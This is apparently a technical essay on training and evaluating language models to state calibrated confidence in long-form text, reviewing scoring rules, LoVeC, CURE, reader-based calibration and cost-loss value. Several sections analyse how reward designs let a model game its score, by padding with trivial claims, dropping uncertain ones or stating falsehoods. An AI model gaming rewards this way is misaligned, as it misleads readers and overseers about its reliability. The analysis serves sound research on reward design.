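In these experiments, someone else chose the questions. When a model chooses its own claims, even a reward that passes the check can encourage it to choose badly. A sum of p² over the claims rewards padding, because it never falls when the model adds a claim. A mean rises whenever the model drops a claim whose p² is below the average, which encourages the model to say less.

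Three obvious repairs are to subtract a fixed penalty for every claim, to add a measure of recall, and to score only a list of questions fixed in advance. The table applies them to four possible responses about Lindqvist, using expected values. The penalty is 0.36, so a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60 percent chance of being true. F1 combines the share of claims that are true with progress towards a target number of facts, here 20. The fixed list contains the original twenty facts, and the response earns 0 for any it leaves out.

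| Response | Mean Brier | Sum of rewards | Mean reward | Sum after charge | F1 | Fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten easy facts | 0.01 | 9.8 | 0.98 | 6.2 | 0.66 | 9.8 |
| All twenty facts | 0.11 | 14.7 | 0.74 | 7.5 | 0.85 | 14.7 |
| All twenty and 20 guesses at 0.1 | 0.10 | 14.9 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 14.7 |
| All twenty and 30 trivial remarks at 0.99 | 0.05 | 44.1 | 0.88 | 26.1 | 0.96 | 14.7 |

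The penalty stops a model from adding guesses but not trivial remarks, such as that Sweden is in Europe. It also rewards a model for splitting "a Swedish chemist" into two claims. F1 discourages a model from leaving out harder facts, but it also rewards trivial remarks and ignores confidence.

Only the fixed list prevents a model from raising its score by leaving facts out or padding the response. However, claims outside the list are not scored, so the 20 guesses don't lower the model's score even though about 18 of them are false. A fixed list is therefore suitable for evaluating confidence, but someone also has to check the claims that are not on it.

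### Fixed questions for free text

Writers can be scored against a fixed list without filling in a form. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores ordinary prose this way, building on a method that Wu and Hartline proposed in 2024. It scores students' reviews of each other's homework, taking the correct answers from the instructor's own reviews. Simply asking a language model to grade the reviews can be unsafe, because a student may expect a higher grade for inventing comments.

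The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model summarizes the instructor's reviews of one assignment as a list of points, such as whether the first step of a proof is correct.
2. For each piece of homework, it records whether the instructor agreed with each point. The share of agreement across all the homework is the base rate for that point.
3. It reads a student's review and records whether the student agreed, disagreed or did not mention each point.
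4. A proper scoring rule compares the student's position on each point with the instructor's. If the student did not mention a point, the rule treats this as a forecast of the base rate.

The student cannot choose the points and gains nothing by hiding an opinion. Here is how one of the scoring rules would work for biographies if the list asked whether a chemist had won a prize and 30 percent of the chemists had.

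| What the response says | Score if she won a prize | Score if she did not |
|---|---|---|
| She won a prize | 1 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about prizes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| She did not win a prize | 0 | 0.71 |

Guessing does not raise the expected score of a model that has only the base rate to go on, because that score is 0.50 whatever the model writes. A model that can identify the correct answer scores best by stating it.

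This rule assumes that a writer either knows the answer or has no information beyond the base rate, which Lu and colleagues found to be a fair description of the student reviews. Language models often fall between these two cases. A model that assigns a 40 percent probability to Lindqvist having won a prize would have an expected score of 0.57 for stating flatly that she did, even though by its own estimate she probably did not. Such a model's response would need to include a probability, which could then be graded with the Brier score.

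Lu and colleagues also adjust the scoring rule for each point so that the total matches instructors' grades as closely as possible while remaining proper. They prove that a poor list of points does not make dishonesty pay, though it would still measure the wrong things. Their experiments concern homework reviews, so using the method to evaluate confidence in a model's biographies is still a proposal. (Scoring a reader's answers to set questions, as Band and colleagues do, also fixes the list in advance.)

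### A confidence for every sentence

*LoVeC* trains a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. Another model rates the sentence's accuracy on the same scale, and the reward is a logarithmic score averaged over the sentences. Averaging could encourage the model to write fewer, safer sentences. The printed code adds a small bonus for accuracy and a large penalty for a missing or invalid confidence. The paper also mentions a reward for informativeness, but the code does not contain one.

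The bonus seems too small to remove the incentive to cheat. Under the printed formula, a completely false sentence with a confidence of 0 scores 31.6. A sentence that has a 70 percent chance of being entirely true, and is otherwise entirely false, has an expected score of only 28.6 if the model reports its confidence honestly, even with the bonus included. In principle, the model could raise its score by replacing its uncertain statements with obvious falsehoods.

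The trained models apparently did not raise their scores by choosing what to say, which may be partly because training also penalized them for moving too far from the original model. The original Llama 3 8B wrote 134 words per response with an average accuracy of 0.72. After reinforcement learning, it wrote 131 words with an average accuracy of 0.73, and a manual check of 100 responses found no repetitive or formulaic text. If the model had dropped its harder claims, its accuracy should have risen more. These measures could still miss a shift towards less useful facts.

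Better evidence comes from a test in which the model assigned confidence to sentences the original model had written, so it could not choose which claims to make. The table shows results for biographies. LUQ, the comparison method, measures agreement between sampled responses. ECE-M is Huang and colleagues' calibration error for graded outcomes.

| Method | Brier score | ECE-M | Rank correlation with accuracy |
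|---|---|---|---|
| LUQ | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Trained model, its own sentences | 0.101 | 0.111 | 0.69 |
| Trained model, fixed sentences | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

Calibration was at least as good on the fixed sentences, so the improvement over LUQ cannot be due to the trained model picking easier claims.

### Separating confidence from content

CURE, the method in *Think Through Uncertainty*, has the model list its claims, reason about how sure it is of each and give each a confidence. After the model has learned this format, CURE trains confidence and accuracy in separate stages.

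During confidence training, a larger model corrects the confidence values in a response without changing its claims. The model being trained then learns to prefer the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so the model cannot gain an advantage by choosing easier ones.

In accuracy training, the reward is 1 − 0.6 for each true claim and −0.6 for each false one. A claim with probability p of being true therefore has an expected reward of p − 0.6, so the model gains by leaving out claims that are less than 60 percent likely to be true. The whole response gets −1 if it fails automatic checks that it answers the question and that its claims are verifiable and match the model's reasoning. These checks guard against irrelevant padding, but a trivial on-topic remark could still pass and receive an expected reward of almost 0.4. Raising the deduction from 0.6 to 1 made responses too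 cautious and lowered recall, as expected when no claim can earn a positive reward.

With Llama 3.1 8B, 65.9 percent of the claims in biographies were true, compared with 45.7 percent for the original model and 47.1 percent for an earlier method whose reward covers accuracy, detail and relevance but not confidence. The paper reports the gain over the earlier method as 39.9 percent, which is a relative increase equal to 18.8 percentage points. The system also deletes claims with a confidence below 0.8 before writing its final answer, so some of the gain may come from making fewer claims. It remained competitive with the original model on a benchmark that measures recall against lists of reference facts.

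The confidence values improved less consistently. On prompts from the FactBench benchmark, the AUROC rose from 0.541 for the original model's token probabilities to 0.667. On biographies, it fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676, and the Brier score was 0.268, which is worse than the 0.25 that would result from stating 0.5 for every claim.

The paper also tested a single reward for both goals, which added 1 − (y − q)² to the reward for each claim. About 95 percent of the confidence values ended up above 0.9. This was miscalibration rather than successful gaming, because honest values would have earned slightly more. If 84 percent of claims are true, stating 0.95 for all of them instead of 0.84 lowers the average reward by only 0.012 per claim. The paper similarly explains that responses differed so much in how many claims were true that the reward for good confidence had little influence.

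The combined formula also undid the charge. For an honest confidence p, the expected reward per claim is

p + 1 − p(1 − p) − 0.6 = p² + 0.4,

so every additional claim pays, including one that is certainly false.

### Letting the final answer decide

Wu and colleagues start from a quiz in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers or declines in line with the threshold t that a user sets. Telling the model a different t for each training question did not achieve this. Its behaviour was largely unaffected by t, and it declined too many questions even when wrong answers lost no points.

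They then had the model state a confidence q instead, and let a program decline for it whenever q was below t. For this version they rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for declining. Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, a right answer earns

q + (q − q²) = 1 − (1 − q)²,

where the first q comes from the thresholds at which the program answers and the bracket from those at which it declines. A wrong answer earns −q + (q − q²) = −q². This is exactly the RLCR reward, so one can read RLCR as the average benefit to users with different tolerance for mistakes.

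Wu and colleagues wanted a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution. They combined the steps' confidences by taking either the product or the minimum, and rewarded the result according to whether the final answer was right. This protects against both kinds of gaming. Adding a trivial step with a confidence of 1 changes neither the product nor the minimum. Leaving out a doubtful step raises the combined confidence, but the model loses reward if its final answers are wrong too often to justify the higher confidence. The user sees the whole solution with the doubtful steps highlighted, so the model does not have to delete them.

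On 100 very hard mathematics problems, taking the minimum raised the AUROC for single steps from 0.617 to 0.788 in a model with 4 billion parameters. The Brier score for steps was 0.251, no better than giving every step the base rate of 54 percent correct. Taking the product gave worse results for steps, with an AUROC of 0.741, because it lets a model be overconfident about each one. Ten step confidences of 0.8 multiply to 0.11, which may be reasonable for a bad solution even though 0.8 is too high for its steps.

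This protection depends on a final answer that someone can check. A biography has no such answer, and most of its claims can be right or wrong without affecting the others.

### Judging only the failures

Evaluators can also distort a score by choosing which claims to grade. After a damaging storm, people may ask why the forecasters gave it only a 10 percent chance and ignore the days with the same forecast and no storm. Forecasters who expect to be judged this way do best by predicting a storm every day. Meteorologists call this the forecaster's dilemma.

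In the earlier example of 100 days with rain on 30, one forecaster said 10 percent on the drier days and 50 percent on the wetter ones. On the 30 rainy days alone, that forecaster's Brier score is 0.34, while someone who always says 100 percent gets a perfect 0. Over all 100 days, the first forecaster scores 0.17 and the second scores 0.70.

The same thing happens if a team collects a model's known errors and grades its confidence, q, on them. Every outcome is 0, so the Brier score is q², and a model that assigns low confidence to every claim scores best. Training on such a collection would teach the model to assign low confidence to its true claims as well.

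A test that includes both true and false claims can still misjudge calibration if their proportions are wrong. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. A team builds a balanced test from the 100 false claims and 100 randomly chosen true ones. Only half of the test claims are true, so the model appears 40 points overconfident, while a model that assigned 0.5 to every claim would look perfectly calibrated. The team can correct this by counting each true claim nine times. The AUROC doesn't need this correction because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

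Selecting difficult prompts is less harmful than selecting wrong answers. FactBench uses prompts that an automatic filter picked as likely to cause errors. The tested model can still get them right or wrong, so its calibration on them is meaningful, though it may differ on ordinary prompts. Evaluators can also safely grade only the claims with a stated confidence above 0.9, because they choose those claims without looking at which ones are true.

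## Does the text leave its reader with well-calibrated beliefs?

A model can attach an accurate probability to every claim and still leave its readers misinformed, because they may misread the probabilities or ignore them. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three ways in which a forecast can be good. It can match what the forecaster believes (consistency), match what happens (quality), and help people make better decisions (value).

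A forecast may have one of these without the others. The Joint Working Group's web page *Forecast verification* gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. Conversely, a computer forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly but may be very useful to the person writing the public forecast.

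Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen note that proper scores encourage consistency. Text that never mentions doubt is inconsistent whenever the writer is unsure, because it doesn't match what the writer believes. Brown, in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty "represents an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally does the most damage to quality and value. A biography of Marta Lindqvist has this fault if it states a guess about her prize with the same certainty as her profession.

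### What a probability is worth to a reader

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the cost-loss model, the usual way to quantify a forecast's value. A user loses L if an event happens and can avoid the loss by taking precautions at a cost of C. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so precautions are worthwhile when p is greater than C/L. For example, if precautions cost a tenth of the loss, they are worthwhile at any probability above 10 percent.

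For a reader, the event could be a false claim, and the precaution would be checking it. Suppose relying on a false claim wastes 20 minutes. Two versions of a text contain the same 100 claims, 30 of them false, but with different stated confidences.

| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 90% on 50 claims, 5 false | 50% on 50 claims, 25 false | 0.17 |
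| Second version | 80% on 80 claims, 16 false | 30% on 20 claims, 14 false | 0.17 |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated. A reader who can check a claim in 3 minutes should check any claim with more than a 15 percent chance of being false. With the first version, the reader checks 50 claims and accepts five errors among the rest. The checking takes 150 minutes and the errors add 100, for a total of 250. With the second version, every claim is above the threshold, so the reader checks all 100 and spends 300 minutes. The next table gives the total minutes for this reader and two slower ones.

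| Minutes to check one claim | Check if chance of error exceeds | Base rate only | First version | Second version | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 300 | 250 | 300 | 90 |
| 6 | 30% | 600 | 400 | 440 | 180 |
| 12 | 60% | 600 | 600 | 560 | 360 |

The second version is no more useful to the fastest reader than knowing only that 30 percent of the claims are false, and the same is true of the first version for the slowest reader.

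The equal Brier scores do mean something, however. Palmer and Richardson cite Murphy's proof that value averaged over all cost-loss ratios equals the Brier skill score. To see why, set L to 1 and take a claim with a stated chance of error p, where y is 1 if the claim is false and 0 if it is true. Readers whose threshold t is below p check the claim and pay t. The others pay y. Averaged over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, the cost is

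p²/2 + (1 − p)y = ½(p − y)² + ½y.

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so a lower Brier score means a lower average cost. Both versions have a skill of 19 percent, and both would save this varied group of readers 19 percent of what perfect knowledge would save, if the savings are totaled across readers before dividing.

Palmer and Richardson also show that a forecast is useful to fewer people when it leaves out probabilities. For rain over Europe in summer 2014, the European ensemble was useful to a much wider range of users than a single detailed forecast, which was no better than the base rate for users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios. A text that states everything flatly resembles the single forecast because it gives cautious and hurried readers the same advice.

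### Scoring text through its reader

Band and colleagues define calibration for long text by the forecasts its reader makes, as in the earlier example of a doctor with a clinical note. Let f(x, z) be the probabilities a reader of text z gives to the possible answers to question x. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if, across all the cases where the reader arrives at the same set of probabilities, each answer is correct as often as its probability implies. A weaker version considers only the answer the reader thinks most likely.

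Under this definition, a reader with fully calibrated forecasts can correctly estimate the average loss from any way of acting on them, and so can choose the best one. But a reader who learned only base rates could also be calibrated, so Band and colleagues trained their model on the logarithmic score, which rewards resolution as well as calibration. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, in two stages.

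The first stage, summary distillation, taught the model to express doubt. For each of 10,000 trivia questions rewritten as requests for a paragraph, an untuned Llama wrote eight paragraphs. Claude 2 then merged them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If one band appeared in six of the eight paragraphs and another in two, the merged paragraph might give the first a 75 percent chance. Llama learned to write such paragraphs directly, so its confidence statements initially reflected how much its own answers varied.

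The second stage, decision-based reinforcement learning, used up to 40,000 further questions. The model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader answered the question from it, and the reward depended on the probability given to the right answer. Consulting people or a large model each time would have been too expensive, so two smaller models imitated Claude's readings. One listed the possible answers in the paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model, the reward was

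ln f(right answer) − 5 × |1 − sum of the probabilities|.

The second term is needed because the simulated reader judges each answer separately. Without it, a paragraph that led the reader to give 0.9 to each of two rival answers would receive a reward of −0.11 if either was right, higher than the −0.69 for an honest 0.5 each. The second term lowers the reward for the 0.9 paragraph to −4.11. Band and colleagues prove that the score is strictly proper for any weight above 1 on this term.

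The baseline was a version of Llama trained by reinforcement learning only to give correct answers. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew. The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how well calibrated the reader's confidence in the most likely answer is.

| Questions and reader | Accuracy: trained for correctness | Accuracy: both stages | ECE: trained for correctness | ECE: first stage only | ECE: both stages |
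|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, simulated | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Trivia, human | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Jeopardy!, simulated | 64.1% | 65.7% | 0.359 | 0.162 | 0.088 |
| Science exams, simulated | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedicine, simulated | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |

The comparison model expressed no doubt, so the simulated evaluation gave all its answers a confidence of 1, and its ECE equals the share of wrong answers. The human readers evidently did the same, since their ECE of 0.404 is exactly the share of answers they marked wrong. This baseline is easy to beat, because a model that gave every answer a confidence of 60 percent would have an ECE near zero. The reliability diagrams are better evidence, because they show that the trained model's confidences vary widely and stay close to the observed accuracy.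 Band and colleagues rejected the logarithmic score for testing because it becomes infinite when a reader gives the right answer a probability of zero. They did not report a Brier score, which would have stayed finite and also measured resolution.

GPT-4 was more accurate on the trivia questions but less well calibrated. When asked to include probabilities, it got 77.7 percent right, with an expected calibration error of 0.212.

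The trained model also wrote biographies of 500 people, a task outside its training. This time Band and colleagues split the texts into claims and checked each one. Accuracy was 46.8 percent and ECE was 0.266, compared with 39.9 percent and 0.601 for the model trained for correctness. They attribute the unexpected gain in accuracy to a higher share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right. An airport forecaster gains the same advantage from a long TEMPO.

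### How much depends on the questions and the reader?

Scoring a text through a reader avoids two difficulties of claim-level methods. Nobody has to split the text into claims, except in the extra test on biographies. Someone other than the model also chooses the questions, so the model gains nothing by adding trivial facts. Leaving out the answer doesn't help either, because the evaluation treats a missing answer as a wrong one given with full confidence.

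The choice of questions still affects the result. The ECE ranged from 0.09 for Jeopardy! questions to 0.34 for biomedical ones. The requests also made the reader's question obvious. One asked for a paragraph about a classic novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea, and the reader then had to name the novel (*Treasure Island*). The training reward therefore did little to calibrate the rest of the paragraph. The biography results partly address this objection, because confidence remained informative throughout the biographies, but their ECE was more than twice that for trivia. Band and colleagues suggest using questions that better represent the decisions people face.

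A second objection is that the result depends on who is reading. The definition at least makes this explicit, since a model is calibrated only for a particular reader, and developers could train a model for a particular group. Also, most of the trained model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. The correlation between two people's readings of its confidence was 0.89, but only 0.63 between people and Claude.

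The human readers were not typical, however. Of 117 crowdworkers who took a first test, 32 passed, and the best 15 from a second test did the main task. Band and colleagues later removed five whose agreement with Claude had dropped sharply, which makes the human and simulated results look more alike. The remaining workers were told to take the text literally, and they saw the correct answer while recording how confident the text was. The experiment therefore shows that careful people can extract well-calibrated numbers from the text, but not that ordinary readers, who also draw on their own knowledge, end up with well-calibrated beliefs.

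Later training methods such as CURE and *LoVeC* mostly base their rewards on the confidence a model states, without involving a reader. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) instead makes a model's claims less specific so that they are more likely to be true. A model unsure whether an event happened in 1938 might write "in the 1930s" rather than adding a percentage or deleting the claim, as Mohri and Hashimoto's method does. The reader is then less likely to believe something false but also learns less.

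### What readers make of "probably"

Words such as "likely" need a numerical meaning before anyone can check their calibration. For the biographies, Band and colleagues gave Claude a list of how people interpret such phrases, taken from a 1990 study by Thomas Wallsten, and let it estimate values for phrases not on the list.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 |
| Likely, probable | 0.75 |
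| Good chance | 0.65 |
| Possible | 0.30 |
| Unlikely | 0.15 |
| Doubtful, improbable | 0.10 |
| Almost impossible | 0.05 |

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* uses a different list for models' ratings of their own claims, in which "high" is 0.7 and "very high" is 1.0. Suppose 90 percent of the claims a model rates "very high" are true. The model is 10 points overconfident on those claims under this list, but it would be perfectly calibrated on them if "very high" meant 0.9. The list also has no value between 0.7 and 1.0, so the model cannot express a confidence of 0.85.

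A single number for each phrase also hides differences between readers. Suppose half of them take "likely" to mean 60 percent and half take it to mean 90 percent, while 75 percent of the claims called "likely" are true. The average interpretation is perfectly calibrated, but every reader is off by 15 points. If checking a claim is worthwhile above a 20 percent chance of error, the readers who assume 90 percent will wrongly skip it.

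Weather services avoid this problem by defining their terms, as in PROB30 or the Shipping Forecast's "later". General prose has no such definitions. Even a text full of percentages can mislead where it expresses uncertainty in words instead. In its biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". A reader would reasonably conclude that it was one or the other, but Byrne was born in South Africa.

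The words a model uses may not match its uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) summarizes earlier research as showing that English-language models are less accurate when they use expressions of certainty. If so, a reader who trusts a statement more because it includes "certainly" would do better to ignore the word. Training may contribute to this mismatch. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites evidence that the models used to grade answers during training tend to favour certainty over accuracy, and that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are right. It also notes that readers take a statement with no words about certainty as a confident one, as Band and colleagues' crowdworkers did with the model that expressed no doubt.

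### When people rely on confident text

Over-reliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. It depends on what people do, so a model's calibration score cannot measure it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* describes ways to measure it directly, such as games in which participants choose when to rely on an AI system.

Length alone can make people more confident. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations increased confidence in a model's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In forecasting terms, the extra length raised readers' probabilities without adding resolution.

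People respond to stated certainty, though perhaps only slightly. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The averages below cover three groups, which received an explanation of the system's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation.

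| | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| System's certainty high | 5.88 |
| System's certainty low | 5.63 |
| System's advice correct | 5.82 |
| System's advice incorrect | 5.68 |

The system's certainty explained about 12 percent of the variation in participants' confidence left after accounting for other factors, and the correctness of its advice explained about 3 percent. The kind of explanation made no difference. Participants remained quite confident even when the system's certainty was low. We can't tell from these ratings whether they were overconfident, because a 5.63 on this scale doesn't correspond to any particular probability of being right.

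Readers can also rely on a model too little. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject advice they should have accepted. Such readers could reject even more good advice if the model sounded less sure. The remedies in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* are therefore meant to make models express uncertainty accurately, for example by changing training rewards to penalize unwarranted certainty.

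### Accept, reject, look up or escalate

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, proposes using a separate confidence for each claim to decide whether to accept it, reject it, look for evidence or pass it to a person. It recommends stricter thresholds where safety matters but doesn't explain how to calculate the thresholds.

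The cost-loss model can supply thresholds for accepting, rejecting or checking a claim. Suppose relying on a false claim wastes 20 minutes, deleting a true one wastes 10, and looking one up takes 3. For a claim with confidence c, accepting loses 20(1 − c) minutes on average and rejecting loses 10c. The reader should accept claims above 0.85, reject those below 0.30, and look up the rest. If only an expert can settle the claim, and that takes 6 minutes, the reader should accept above 0.70, reject below 0.60, and ask the expert only in between. These thresholds assume that the confidences are calibrated.

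In the study, GPT-4o mini splits each answer into claims of at most 15 words. The confidence in a claim is

α × (share of sampled answers that contain it) + (1 − α) × (verification score).

The verification score is a stated confidence for some models and the geometric mean of the claim's token probabilities for others. The weight α was chosen on separate data where possible and was otherwise 0. A fitted curve then corrects the result. The method needs roughly six model calls for an answer with about four claims.

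The tests used 1,500 trivia questions and about 400 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The baseline is an uncorrected confidence score for the whole answer. This score comes from token probabilities for the first four models and from the model's stated confidence for DeepSeek-R1. There are no claim-level results for a sixth model, GPT-4.

| Model | Trivia ECE: answer | Trivia ECE: claims | Trivia Brier: answer | Trivia Brier: claims | TruthfulQA ECE: answer | TruthfulQA ECE: claims |
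|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.357 | 0.386 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.123 | 0.265 | 0.358 | 0.241 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.126 | 0.508 | 0.198 | 0.187 | 0.419 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.006 | 0.163 | 0.208 | 0.277 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.325 | 0.066 |

The paper concludes that its method reduces calibration error on factual questions, but on trivia it did so for only two of the five models. The most striking result, GPT-4o's ECE of 0.006, came with a worse Brier score and a drop in AUROC from 0.765 to 0.623. If both sets of scores refer to the same outcomes, the cost-loss argument above implies that the better-calibrated confidences would be less valuable to readers on average.

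The study did not test any decisions. Its closest measure is the average error rate among accepted answers as a user accepts more of them, starting with the most confident. For Llama on trivia, this was 0.523 for the baseline and 0.466 for the claim-level method. Correcting the baseline with a fitted curve reduced its ECE to 0.013 but left the error rate at 0.523, because the correction kept the answers in the same order. An earlier claim-checking method, HalluMeasure, had the lowest error rate (0.400) despite an ECE of 0.242. A user who can check only a fixed number of answers needs them ranked well, while one who sets a threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be also needs accurate probabilities.

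On TruthfulQA, the claim-level method increased the ECE for four of the five models. GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.370, below chance, so it tended to be more confident in false claims than in true ones. The paper attributes this to the model stating misconceptions fluently and with high confidence, and recommends adding outside evidence or cross-examination, in which one model questions another about its answer. Cross-examination lowered GPT-4o's ECE to 0.112, but its AUROC was still below chance at 0.411. It worked much better for DeepSeek-R1, with an ECE of 0.066 and an AUROC of 0.924.
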